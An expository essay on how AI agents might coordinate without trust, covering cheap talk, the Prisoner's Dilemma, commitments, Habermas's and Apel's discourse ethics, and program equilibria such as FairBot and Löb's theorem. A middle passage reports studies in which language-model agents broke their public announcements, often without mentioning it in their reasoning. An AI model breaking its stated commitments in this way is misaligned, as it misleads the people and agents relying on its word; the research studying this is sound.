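# Verifiable commitments and transparent code in place of trust between AI agents

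## Why agents need grounds to rely on each other

AI agents are programs, most of them now running on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision. Companies are starting to let these agents trade, share data and divide up work with one another. People who want to act together usually talk first, which helps because the listener can mostly assume that the speaker means what they say. Nobody knows whether that assumption makes sense between two pieces of software. Engineers and game theorists have proposed other grounds for reliance, such as letting agents read each other's source code or exchange cryptographic proofs. Philosophers have reason to ask whether these methods replace the assumption or only hide the need for it.

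The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new research centre with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of a manufacturer that needs a new supplier for a component. An AI agent acts for each company, and the two companies have never done business. The supplier's agent says that the component meets the specification, that its carbon footprint is low, and that the company is financially stable. The buyer's agent cannot check these claims because the relevant records are confidential, and the supplier cannot tell whether the buyer is serious. Human auditors resolve such doubts today, but they are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. The centre hypothesises that the supplier could instead prove its claims cryptographically without revealing those records.

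Relying on the supplier raises two problems. Only the supplier knows some of the relevant facts, such as whether it is solvent. It also has yet to act, and even a perfect proof that it is solvent today does not ensure that it will ship the goods in March.

### When words carry information

Economists call the supplier's statements *cheap talk* because they cost nothing to send, bind no one and give the receiver nothing to check. Such statements can still be useful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer that must assign a new recruit, Sally, to either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can rely on what she says.

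If the demanding job instead pays better, Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say "my ability is high" whether or not it's true, so the employer learns nothing from hearing it. If the employer considers high and low ability equally likely, its best choice is to give her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. If Sally is able, she and the employer then both get 0, whereas they would have got 2 and 1 respectively if the employer had known her ability.

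A supplier with high emissions wants the buyer to think they are low just as much as a clean supplier does. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives the general rule that when the sender always wants the same response, messages carry no information in any equilibrium. This hurts the honest supplier as well as the buyer, because a dishonest supplier would make any claim the honest one could make. When interests partly overlap, vague statements can still convey something, and they can be more precise the closer the interests are.

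### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Even when the facts are settled, agents may not know what the others will do. *Coordination* is when two or more agents fit their actions together so that each can rely on what the others will do. A *strategy* is a player's full plan of action for a game, and a *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is by that player's own standards. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy.

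The standard hard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, best known as a story about two suspects in separate cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) also tells it as a trade, in which two people each prefer the other's cap to their own and must decide whether to hand theirs over. The buyer and the supplier fit that version. Suppose the goods are worth 1 to the supplier and 2 to the buyer, and the payment is worth 1 to the buyer and 2 to the supplier. Each side must decide whether to send what it holds before it sees what the other has done. Sending counts as cooperating, and keeping counts as defecting. Each side ends up with 2 if both send and 1 if both keep. If only one sends, the sender has 0 and the other side has both items, worth 3.

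| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the same numbers.

If the supplier ships, the buyer gets 2 by paying and 3 by not paying. If the supplier does not ship, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by not paying. Not paying, or defecting, is better by 1 whatever the supplier does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The supplier faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, because a side that switches from it alone loses 1, while in every other outcome a cooperating side gains 1 by defecting.

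For the argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so knowing more about what the other side wants would not help. The payoffs must be complete, which Critch makes a condition. If defecting would also damage the buyer's reputation, that loss belongs in the table, and the 3 was wrong. The argument assumes that the two sides meet only once and that nobody enforces a deal between them.

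### Why a promise changes nothing

Suppose the supplier's agent says, "I will ship; please pay." Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for whether such a message should be believed. A message about one's own plans is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The supplier's message fails this test because the supplier gains from being paid whether or not it intends to ship. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. The supplier's message fails this test too, because if the buyer believes it and pays, the supplier gets 3 by keeping the goods and 2 by shipping them. Being believed would not help the supplier anyway, since even a buyer who is certain of delivery does better not to pay.

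Two friends who want to eat together and have to pick one of several equally good restaurants can solve their problem completely by talking. If one says "I'm going to the second one," the statement passes both tests. The supplier's promise fails because of the numbers in the table, which the announcement doesn't change.

That theory assumes players care only about the payoffs in the table. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people lie less than it predicts, and that in experiments with moderate stakes, people often behave as if they want to cooperate as long as the other side does. Results so far are mixed on whether language models inherit any of these tendencies.

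Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games in which every player's intended action was public before anyone moved. The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, usually without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Because the researchers had assigned the announcements, the figure measures how little the announcements influenced the models' choices rather than how often the models set out to deceive.

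A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed that weakness. Groups of five agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted, over ten rounds. How often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any member makes, but broke 61.9% of them in one where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Some broken announcements were harmless. In a game where agents split a meal bill equally, the Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and all did better than they would have at equilibrium.

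The mixed groups are more relevant to agents from different makers. Some models treated an announcement as binding and others treated it as non-binding, which created a gap in payoffs that appeared in the first round and never closed. A buyer's agent that treats announcements as binding could lose steadily to a supplier's agent that does not, even if nobody designed either to cheat.

Non-binding messages did change agents' behavior in one study. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Messages cut the rate at which agents switched action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised the share of mutually cooperative outcomes by 26 to 30 percentage points. But two of the four models account for most of the average effect, and without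 messages they switched action in more than nine rounds out of ten, which no incentive in these games explains. Repeated play also lets a player punish or reward the other's last move, which a one-shot game does not. The finding is a reason to doubt that small models play as theory assumes, but it gives an agent that does play that way no more reason to rely on the supplier's promise.

### What a commitment adds

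A *commitment* is a step that restricts one's own later choices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of many AI agents can fail, requires that going back on the action be impossible or leave the actor much worse off. A commitment is *credible* if others have good grounds to expect it to hold. The survey's definition requires only that others believe in the commitment, which seems too weak, since a good liar can create that belief.

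Suppose the supplier posts a deposit of 2 and loses it if it fails to ship. Defection now brings the supplier 1 instead of 3 when the buyer pays, and minus 1 instead of 1 when the buyer does not, so shipping is the better choice in both cases. But this one-sided commitment leaves the supplier worse off than before, because the buyer can count on delivery, withhold payment and collect 3. To prevent this, both sides would have to post deposits, or the supplier would need a *conditional commitment*, one whose content depends on what the other party does or has committed to. For example, the supplier could commit to shipping if the buyer is bound to pay.

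People have long had ways to overcome the dilemma. A sincere promise gives the other side a reason to expect that it will be kept, because the speaker means it and accepts blame for breaking it. Someone who breaks a promise also gets a bad reputation and loses future business, provided that others can recognise them next time. The injured party can also sue, and a court can order the other side to keep the promise or pay damages.

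The machine substitutes go at the same problem differently:

- With readable code, each agent inspects the other's program before acting and lets its own action depend on what it finds, a setting that theorists analyse through *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium between the programs themselves.
- With a cryptographic commitment, an agent fixes a value or a course of action in a form that mathematics or secure hardware prevents it from quietly changing.
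- With a formal protocol, agreed rules determine which messages count and what follows from each, whatever the sender had in mind.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis behind the agency's funding programme, lists access to another agent's code and credible commitments among the things that agents can offer each other and people cannot. It also treats a security protocol as a kind of contract. The old and new remedies overlap. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro starts from the contracts that companies sign when they distrust each other, and describes language-model agents that negotiate such agreements and then enforce them as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out the terms. Readable code was further from use when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* appeared, as its benefits were still theoretical and it had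 no practical applications. The same survey warns that agents able to make credible commitments can also make credible threats. Ransomware, for example, works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the files on payment.

### Two claims about what the machines do without

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that people who talk in order to reach agreement cannot avoid presupposing two things. One is that speakers implicitly vouch for what they say, including that they say it sincerely (he calls these *validity claims*). The other is *mutual recognition*, in which each party treats the other as entitled to demand and receive reasons. The substitutes listed above seem to need neither presupposition.

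The *bypass claim* is the view that agents with verification and enforced commitments coordinate without the presuppositions of discourse.

The *relocation claim* is the view that these presuppositions remain but move to designers, protocols, institutions or an earlier negotiation.

Both have forerunners in the dispute over blockchains. *Trust in blockchain-based systems* quotes the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, which offered a system based on "cryptographic proof instead of trust". *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), however, lists what users still have to trust: the cryptography, the contract code, the developers, and most of the other users not to collude. *Blockchain as a confidence machine* also rejects the label "trustless" and proposes "confidence" instead. Among recent work on AI agents, ARIA's thesis comes nearest to the bypass claim, since it proposes to make progress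 on coordination separately from alignment, even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". None of this is yet about discourse. A blockchain user's dependence on bug-free code is an example of *reliance*, which is counting on something to behave in a certain way without thinking that it owes this to anyone, as people do with bridges.

The bypass claim requires a case in which two agents reach the 2, 2 outcome and code, proofs, penalties and incentives fully explain why each could count on the other. The case fails if the explanation must also include one party taking another at its word or owing it a justification. The relocation claim requires an identifiable step where somebody must be sincere or must answer to somebody else, and without which the coordination would fail. This step might occur in choosing the protocol or certifying the supplier's records. It is not enough to show that human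 beings built the agents or that some component went unchecked.

Both claims can be true if the bypass claim covers only what passes between the two agents while they trade. They conflict if it extends to the whole arrangement, including whoever wrote the agents, chose the rules and vouched for the records.

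## What discourse ethics says speakers presuppose

Discourse ethics is a moral theory developed by the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) and Karl-Otto Apel, who agreed on much but not on how to prove it. They argue that people who try to settle something by talking have to take certain things for granted, and that some of these are moral. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, Habermas objected to treating technical control as all there is to reason. He bases his own account of reason on what people do in ordinary conversation.

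### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a human sales manager at the supplier tells the buyer, "I will deliver on Friday." Habermas (1998), in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, which includes a central chapter of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), holds that someone who says this to reach an understanding vouches for three things at once. The buyer can reject the statement by disputing any one of them.

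- The manager claims *truth* for what she says or assumes about the world, for instance that the goods exist and that a truck can arrive by Friday. The buyer can answer, "You can't. The parts are still at sea."
- She claims *rightness*, meaning that the norms both sides accept entitle her to make this promise. The buyer can answer, "You have no authority to promise that."
- She claims *truthfulness*, or sincerity, meaning that she intends to do what she says. The buyer can answer, "You just want me to stop calling your competitors."

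Habermas gives the example of a professor who asks a student in a seminar for a glass of water. The student could reply that he isn't her employee, that she only wants to embarrass him, or that the nearest tap is too far away.

Usually one claim is in the foreground. If the manager is promising something, that claim is rightness, because she is taking on an obligation. If she is disclosing her plans, it is sincerity, and if she is forecasting, it is truth. The other claims stay in the background, but the buyer can still challenge them.

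These claims help coordinate action because the speaker offers a kind of warranty, a commitment to give reasons if the listener asks. A buyer who accepts the warranty can plan around Friday. This involves mutual recognition, since the buyer is entitled to ask for reasons and the manager is obliged to give them.

The manager can argue that the truck will make it, but she cannot convince the buyer by argument that she is sincere. Habermas accepts that only her later conduct can show this. Sincerity is therefore close to what an economist would call a track record, except that the manager has also taken on an obligation to act consistently with her words.

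### Communicative and strategic action

In *communicative action*, people coordinate by reaching an agreement that each accepts for reasons. In *strategic action*, a person influences others to reach their own fixed goals. People who act communicatively also have their own goals, and the sales manager may be thinking of her bonus, but they pursue these goals only if they can fit their plans together based on a shared view of the situation.

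The two differ in what the speaker can rely on when the listener refuses. Habermas describes a flight attendant who tells a passenger to stop smoking. If the passenger refuses, the attendant can point to the safety regulations, and the passenger can question whether they are lawful or justified. Someone who wants the smoking to stop but appeals to no rule can only point to a penalty or a reward. Habermas says this person raises a *power claim* instead of a validity claim.

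By this test, the deposit that a supplier forfeits if it fails to ship counts as strategic action. It gives the buyer good grounds to expect delivery by changing what the supplier stands to lose, and nobody has to be convinced that delivering is right.

A hidden aim is another mark of strategic action. Habermas borrows a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin between what speakers do in saying something, such as promising or warning, and the effects they produce by saying it, such as alarm. In one of his examples, a speaker asks a friend to give a third person some money, secretly intending it to pay for preparing a burglary. The friend would refuse if she knew, so the speaker has to hide this purpose. But being open about an aim isn't enough to make speech communicative, as a bank robber's demand for cash shows.

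A game theorist might object that reaching agreement is itself a goal, which would make communicative action one more way of pursuing goals. Habermas replies that nobody can produce another person's agreement, because the listener has to give it freely, and the parties would not count bought or forced assent as agreement. This seems right about how the participants see it, and Habermas draws his distinction from their point of view. But an outside observer can still describe the manager as someone who gets a higher payoff when the buyer agrees.

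### What people presuppose when they argue

If the buyer doubts the Friday date, the two can start making threats, stop talking, or argue about whether the date is realistic. Habermas reserves the word *discourse* for the last of these. He holds that people who argue in earnest presuppose four things:

1. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is missing because the others kept them out.
2. All participants have an equal chance to contribute.
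3. The participants mean what they say.
4. Nobody is under coercion, so that only the better argument decides.

Maeve Cooke, who edited Habermas's essays, mentions further presuppositions in her introduction, including that nobody has knowingly suppressed a relevant argument and that everyone uses words the same way.

Cooke and Habermas both acknowledge that real discussions almost never meet these conditions. They call the presuppositions idealising, meaning that people act as if the conditions held well enough. The evidence for this is how people react when they discover that a condition was not met. Suppose the buyer and the manager agree that Friday is realistic, and the buyer then learns that the manager had told her foreman to keep quiet about a broken machine. The buyer would want to reopen the question, even if the machine could be repaired in time. Habermas also points out that it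 makes sense to say "I talked him into it with lies" but sounds wrong to say "I convinced him with lies."

### Why a lie depends on honest speech

Habermas thinks that communicative speech is the basic kind and that strategic speech is *parasitic* on it. For deception, the argument runs as follows:

1. A liar succeeds only if the listener understands and accepts what the liar says.
2. The listener accepts it because she assumes that the speaker is sincere and is trying to reach an understanding with her.
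3. If she finds out that the speaker isn't, the lie fails.
4. Sincere speech does not need lies in order to work.
5. Deceptive speech therefore depends on sincere speech, and sincere speech does not depend on deceptive speech.

As the case of Sally and her employer showed, a lie can benefit the liar only if listeners have some reason to believe what they hear. An economist could accept all of this but would explain the listener's belief by the speaker's incentives or record, without mentioning what speakers owe each other. The argument shows that liars need people to believe them, but not that believing someone involves recognising them as a person who owes reasons.

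Habermas's deeper version of the argument concerns meaning. He says we understand an utterance when we know what would make it acceptable, including the kinds of reasons the speaker could give for it. He adds that people can learn a language only by taking part in practices that show which utterances its speakers accept as valid. On this view, liars and robbers rely on a skill they learned from people who were mostly trying to understand each other. This is a plausible account of how people learn to speak, but a skill can outlast the conditions in which someone learned it, so how people learned a language does not settle what they presuppose when they use it.

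### Threats, bargaining and the weaker kind of understanding

A cashier can understand a bank robber who shouts "Hands up!" without supposing that the robber has any right to the money. Hard bargaining raises the same difficulty. In an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990), Apel himself remarks that members of a mafia could reach a consensus by negotiating over their common interest in an undisturbed drug trade. He calls this strategic rationality and doesn't doubt that it can succeed.

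In a 1988 essay, Habermas argues that a threat has lost the binding force of ordinary speech and depends instead on something like a gun. People also reject threats differently from ordinary requests. Someone who tells a blackmailer "you have nothing you can use against me" is disputing his power and doesn't need to dispute his right to make the demand.

Apel objected that the parasitism argument works for concealed strategic speech but not for openly strategic speech, because a threat or a hard bargain need not deceive anyone. He thought that only an argument from what people presuppose when they argue could show that speech aimed at understanding is more basic than strategic speech.

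In 1996 Habermas accepted that bare announcements and demands look like counterexamples to his theory, since the speaker isn't seeking consensus. He revised the theory to distinguish two kinds of communicative action. In *strong communicative action*, the parties can dispute all three validity claims, and they accept norms that bind them both. In *weak communicative action*, only truth and sincerity are at stake.

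Weak communicative action also involves a different sort of reason. Suppose the manager says she is sending the goods on Friday because she needs the warehouse space. The buyer doesn't care about the warehouse, but he can see that this is a good reason for her, and so a reason for him to take the announcement seriously. Habermas calls such reasons *actor-relative*. If she promises delivery, the buyer can also appeal to the norm that promises are binding, which is a reason for both of them.

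| What the supplier says | What the buyer can dispute | Reasons for going along |
|---|---|---|
| "I promise to deliver on Friday" (strong communicative action) | Truth, sincerity and rightness | Reasons that both sides share |
| "I'm sending it on Friday because I need the space" (weak communicative action) | Truth and sincerity | The supplier's own reasons, which the buyer can follow |
| "Pay by Friday or I'll sell to your rival" (strategic action) | Whether the supplier would or could do it, and whether it would hurt | The buyer's wish to avoid a loss |

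Habermas now grants that a listener can challenge a threat much like an announcement, by saying "you don't really mean it" or "you have nothing on me". He still classes threats as strategic, because the purpose of deterring someone overshadows the announcement. In strategic dealings, the listener can no longer rely on the speaker's word and has to infer what the speaker will do. His example is the Cuban missile crisis, in which a shot across the bows of Russian ships showed the Soviets that the Americans were serious, which a verbal announcement could not have done.

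Under the revised theory, a machine substitute has less to replace than under the original. Two parties that only announce their plans to each other don't have to recognise mutual obligations, but they still expect each other not to deceive. Habermas names this expectation as the only limit that weak communicative action places on parties pursuing their own success.

### Apel's performative contradiction

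Apel's argument starts from the position of somebody who disputes the theory. Such a person commits a *performative contradiction*, which is a conflict between what someone asserts and what they have to presuppose in order to assert it. A standard example is "I hereby assert that I do not exist." The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who argues seriously claims that what they say is valid for others as well as for themselves.
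2. In making that claim, they presuppose that reasons could in principle lead others to agree, and that everyone who might join the argument has equal rights in it.
3. Anyone who argues against these presuppositions is arguing, and so presupposes them.
4. Nobody can therefore argue against them without a performative contradiction.

One objection is that the argument is circular, because it relies on the rules it is supposed to justify. Apel agrees that nobody can derive these rules from anything else without circularity. All attempts to justify a first principle this way, he says, end in an infinite regress, a circle or a dogma. But he denies that justifying something always means deriving it from something else. If anyone who tries to prove or refute the rules ends up relying on them, he takes this as a sign that people cannot argue without them.

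That defence depends on the list of presuppositions being correct. A speaker who asserts their own non-existence clearly contradicts themselves. Apel puts the assertion "I am not obliged to recognise all possible members of the community of argument as having equal rights" in the same class, but the contradiction there is harder to find, because two landowners could seriously discuss whether to ignore their tenants' views.

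In *Argumentative Discourse*, a sympathetic reconstruction of Apel's position, Kettner (2017) suggests how Apel could respond. Someone who thinks a claim is true does not think it is true only for the people in the room, so it has to be valid for anyone with whom the reasons for it can be shared. The landowners would then have to expect their conclusion to stand up to the tenants' objections too. This gives them a reason to hear the tenants out, but hardly a reason to treat them as equals in anything else. Kettner draws a similar distinction between the thin but universally valid morality he finds in the practice of arguing and a wider ethos of discourse, which that morality does not imply.

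### The sceptic who will not argue

Apel's argument applies only to people who argue, so a sceptic could avoid it by refusing to argue. Apel replies that anyone who even asks whether morality binds them has already begun to argue. That is a good answer to a sceptic who publishes papers, but it doesn't apply to one who says nothing.

Habermas also tried to answer the silent sceptic. He argued that such a person can stay out of philosophical debates but still lives among people who make claims on him and expect a yes or a no. He also argued that the sceptic could not withdraw from that life entirely without serious mental illness or suicide. True or not, this is a claim about how human beings live, and Habermas needs more than logic to support it.

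Kettner offers a different reason for staying in the argument. People may get acceptance by buying approval, silencing dissenters or putting them under social pressure, but they still won't have found out who was right. He concludes that no other practice can replace argument, though this gives sceptics a reason to stay only if they want to know who is right.

### From rules of argument to duties

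Someone who keeps every rule while arguing might see no reason to keep them elsewhere. The manager could debate the delivery date fairly and then sell the goods to somebody else. Apel raises this objection himself in Benhabib and Dallmayr's volume, and replies that people can justify a disputed claim from any other part of life only through argument. Anyone who wants a justified solution to a conflict has therefore accepted the rules of argument for that conflict too. This again depends on what the parties want, since a party that would prefer to bargain or fight has not accepted those rules.

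Apel also concedes a problem that applies to agents that cannot inspect each other. Two politicians negotiating over disarmament might both accept discourse ethics in good faith, but neither can be certain that the other does, and each is responsible for other people's safety. He thinks it would be irresponsible for them simply to assume that the other side will follow the rules, and he calls this the basic paradox of political ethics. Even two sincere parties can therefore lack grounds to rely on each other, and discourse ethics alone doesn't supply those grounds.

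Habermas claims less than Apel on this point. When a critic summarised his theory as saying that speakers are "required" to be truthful, Habermas objected that the word sounded like a norm. He preferred to speak of "general conditions" that must hold for people to reach a communicative agreement. On this reading, the presuppositions describe what agreement involves and leave open whether anyone has a duty to seek it.

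### Beings that never argue

A being that never asserts anything cannot commit a performative contradiction. Two programs that exchange bids under fixed rules violate none of the presuppositions of argument, so Apel's proof does not establish any duties for them. He says that human beings can never relate to one another purely strategically, but his reason is that they are creatures of language who must share meaning and truth with others to think at all.

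Habermas accepts that people can coordinate without talk aimed at agreement. Strategic action is one of his two basic ways of coordinating, and he allows that money can steer people's decisions in a market. But he doubts that strategic actors could produce a stable social order on their own. In 1988 he wrote that, as far as he had followed the debates, game theorists could explain how they could do so no more convincingly than Thomas Hobbes had in the seventeenth century. That is a judgement about the state of a research field, and it leaves open whether somebody might build such an order among machines.

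## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Building a stable order among purely strategic machines requires dealing with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which promises do not stop a buyer and a supplier from defecting. Theorists have known since the 1980s that players can avoid this outcome if they can show each other exactly how they will decide, which is possible for software but not for people.

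### The program game

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them in an ordinary game. Each program receives the other's source code as input before it outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs that the ordinary game assigns to those two actions. If the buyer submits program P and the supplier submits program Q, the buyer's action is P(Q), the output of P when it reads Q, and the supplier's action is Q(P). In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

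*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea of programs that read each other's code to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), who showed that it makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) later showed the same thing, and Tennenholtz named the equilibrium "program equilibrium".

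The payoffs in the table are the same as before, and the two sides still meet only once. But the argument for defection assumed that a buyer's switch from paying to not paying would not affect the supplier's action. In the program game, a buyer who switches programs also changes what the supplier's program reads, which may change what that program does.

Two programs that always defect, whatever code they read, are still in equilibrium. Letting programs read each other's code makes better equilibria possible, but it doesn't remove this one or determine which one designers should aim for.

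### Matching the other side's code

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all used essentially the same program: if the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect. (A program can make this comparison if it has access to its own file, or if its author uses a known trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text.)

Suppose both sides submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 2. If the buyer submits a different program, the supplier's program defects. The buyer then gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both payoffs are below 2, so the buyer has no reason to switch, and neither does the supplier.

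But the program compares text, so, as Critch points out, adding a comment to a copy is enough to make the original defect, even though a comment has no effect on what a program does. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast episode about this research, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one author who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two instructions mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other and both sides get 1.

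In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues consider giving a program a list of approved partners. They object that somebody outside the program then has to work out in advance who belongs on it.

Oesterheld suggests that the two designers could also agree on an exact text beforehand, with one proposing a program and asking the other to submit the same one. This is still cheap talk, but it works better than the supplier's promise to ship. A designer who proposes the code-matching program and then secretly submits something else gets at most 1, so lying gains nothing. If the other designer believes the proposal, the proposer does best by following through, as with the two friends choosing a restaurant. But designers who write their programs years apart may never have this conversation.

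### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. They credit the result about how FairBot plays against itself to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

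A proof here is a string of symbols that follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, so a machine can check it. The usual axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Source code is text, and logicians can encode text as numbers, so "program Q cooperates when it reads program P" becomes a statement about numbers that may be provable from the axioms.

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot finds a short proof of this and cooperates too. If its axioms are sound, they prove only true statements, so it finds no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, and it defects. Soundness also means that no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate.

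If the buyer and the supplier both submit FairBot, the two programs cooperate, though this is much harder to see. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both should fail to find a proof and defect. Critch put this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them, as well as Critch himself, initially got it wrong.

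The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if the axioms prove "□X implies X", where □X means "X has a proof", then they also prove X. The axioms can therefore prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only for statements that they can already prove. This is surprising because it seems like something anyone who relies on the axioms could accept for every X. But if the axioms proved "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", for example, they would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

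Let A be the statement that the buyer's program cooperates with the supplier's, and B the statement that the supplier's program cooperates with the buyer's. Barasz and colleagues then reason as follows:

1. The buyer's code shows that its program cooperates if B has a proof, so the axioms prove "□B implies A". The supplier's code likewise gives "□A implies B".
2. It follows that if A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true.
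3. A proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. The axioms therefore prove "□(A and B) implies (A and B)".
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".
6. The buyer's program finds a proof of B, the supplier's program finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem explains how step 5 can produce a proof that seems to come from nothing. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then X". Suppose that L has a proof. Then the axioms also prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Combining this fact with L gives a proof of X, and by the theorem's assumption, X is true if it has a proof. This reasoning shows that if L has a proof, then X. Since L is equivalent to that statement, the reasoning is also a proof of L. L therefore has a proof, and X follows.

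The proof refers to itself, but it is finite, and each program can find it without waiting for the other to move first.

The pair is also an equilibrium. A buyer whose program faces FairBot cannot get more than the 2 from mutual cooperation, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Cooperation no longer depends on the programs having the same comments, spacing or programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can cooperate even if they use different axioms, provided the axioms have enough in common.

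They consider it a weakness that FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, since it could get 3 from them by defecting. They therefore propose PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld is unsure how much FairBot loses by not exploiting them, because an opponent's designer could choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and programs that check how others treat that cooperator. Exploiting the cooperator would then be a mistake.

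### Proof searches that have to stop

FairBot as described cannot be run, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, and a search for a proof that does not exist would go on forever. A real program has to stop searching at some point, for instance after checking every possible proof of up to k characters.

The limit on proof length affects whether a program cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program whose only instruction is to defect, because no proof that short exists. They estimate that a billion characters would be enough for the proof in any reasonable proof language.

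A limit also seems to bring back the circle. If the buyer's program has to prove that the supplier's program will find a proof about the buyer's program, and so on, the argument should soon exceed any fixed length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that shows otherwise. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". Suppose the axioms prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then there is some threshold above which the axioms prove p(k) for every k. (Critch's theorem also covers limits other than k itself, provided they grow fast enough.)

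The proof fits within the limit because a single general proof covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the symbols needed to write that number, and one billion has only ten digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit, and both programs find it when their limits are high enough, even if their limits and code differ.

This result extends cooperation by proof to agents with limited time and memory, but it does not make the search for a proof practical. The programs go through all strings in alphabetical order, and with 50 symbols there are 50 to the power of k strings of length k. Critch and colleagues expect the results to carry over to real verification software, which searches more efficiently. Checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, so a designer could also send a proof along with the code.

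### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. The buyer's program could simulate the supplier's program playing against it and copy the result. But if the supplier's program does the same, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever produces an answer.

A program that simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action can loop forever if the opponent does the same. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

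Suppose the buyer submits this program and the supplier submits one that always defects. With probability e, the buyer's program cooperates and the supplier gets 3. With probability 1 − e, the buyer's program simulates the supplier's, copies its defection, and the supplier gets 1. The supplier's average payoff is

3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e.

The supplier would get 2 by cooperating and 1 + 2e by defecting, so it does better by cooperating as long as e is below one half. If e is 0.1, it would get 1.2 by defecting.

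Defecting only some of the time does not help either. If the supplier's program cooperates with probability q, the buyer's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, because the simulated copy reads the same input as the original and so cooperates just as often. In this game, a player gains 2 whenever the other side cooperates and gives up 1 whenever it cooperates itself, starting from the 1 it gets if both defect. The supplier's average payoff is therefore

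1 + 2[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)q.

When e is below one half, this rises steadily with q and reaches 2 when q is 1. Always cooperating is the supplier's best choice, so two of these programs form an equilibrium.

The simulations also end. When two such programs meet, the program at each level of simulation cooperates outright with probability e, which stops the chain, so the chain continues beyond n levels with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With e at 0.1, the programs run nine simulations on average, and the chain goes past 50 levels only about once in 200 times. The program at the last level cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so the original pair both cooperate however long the chain was.

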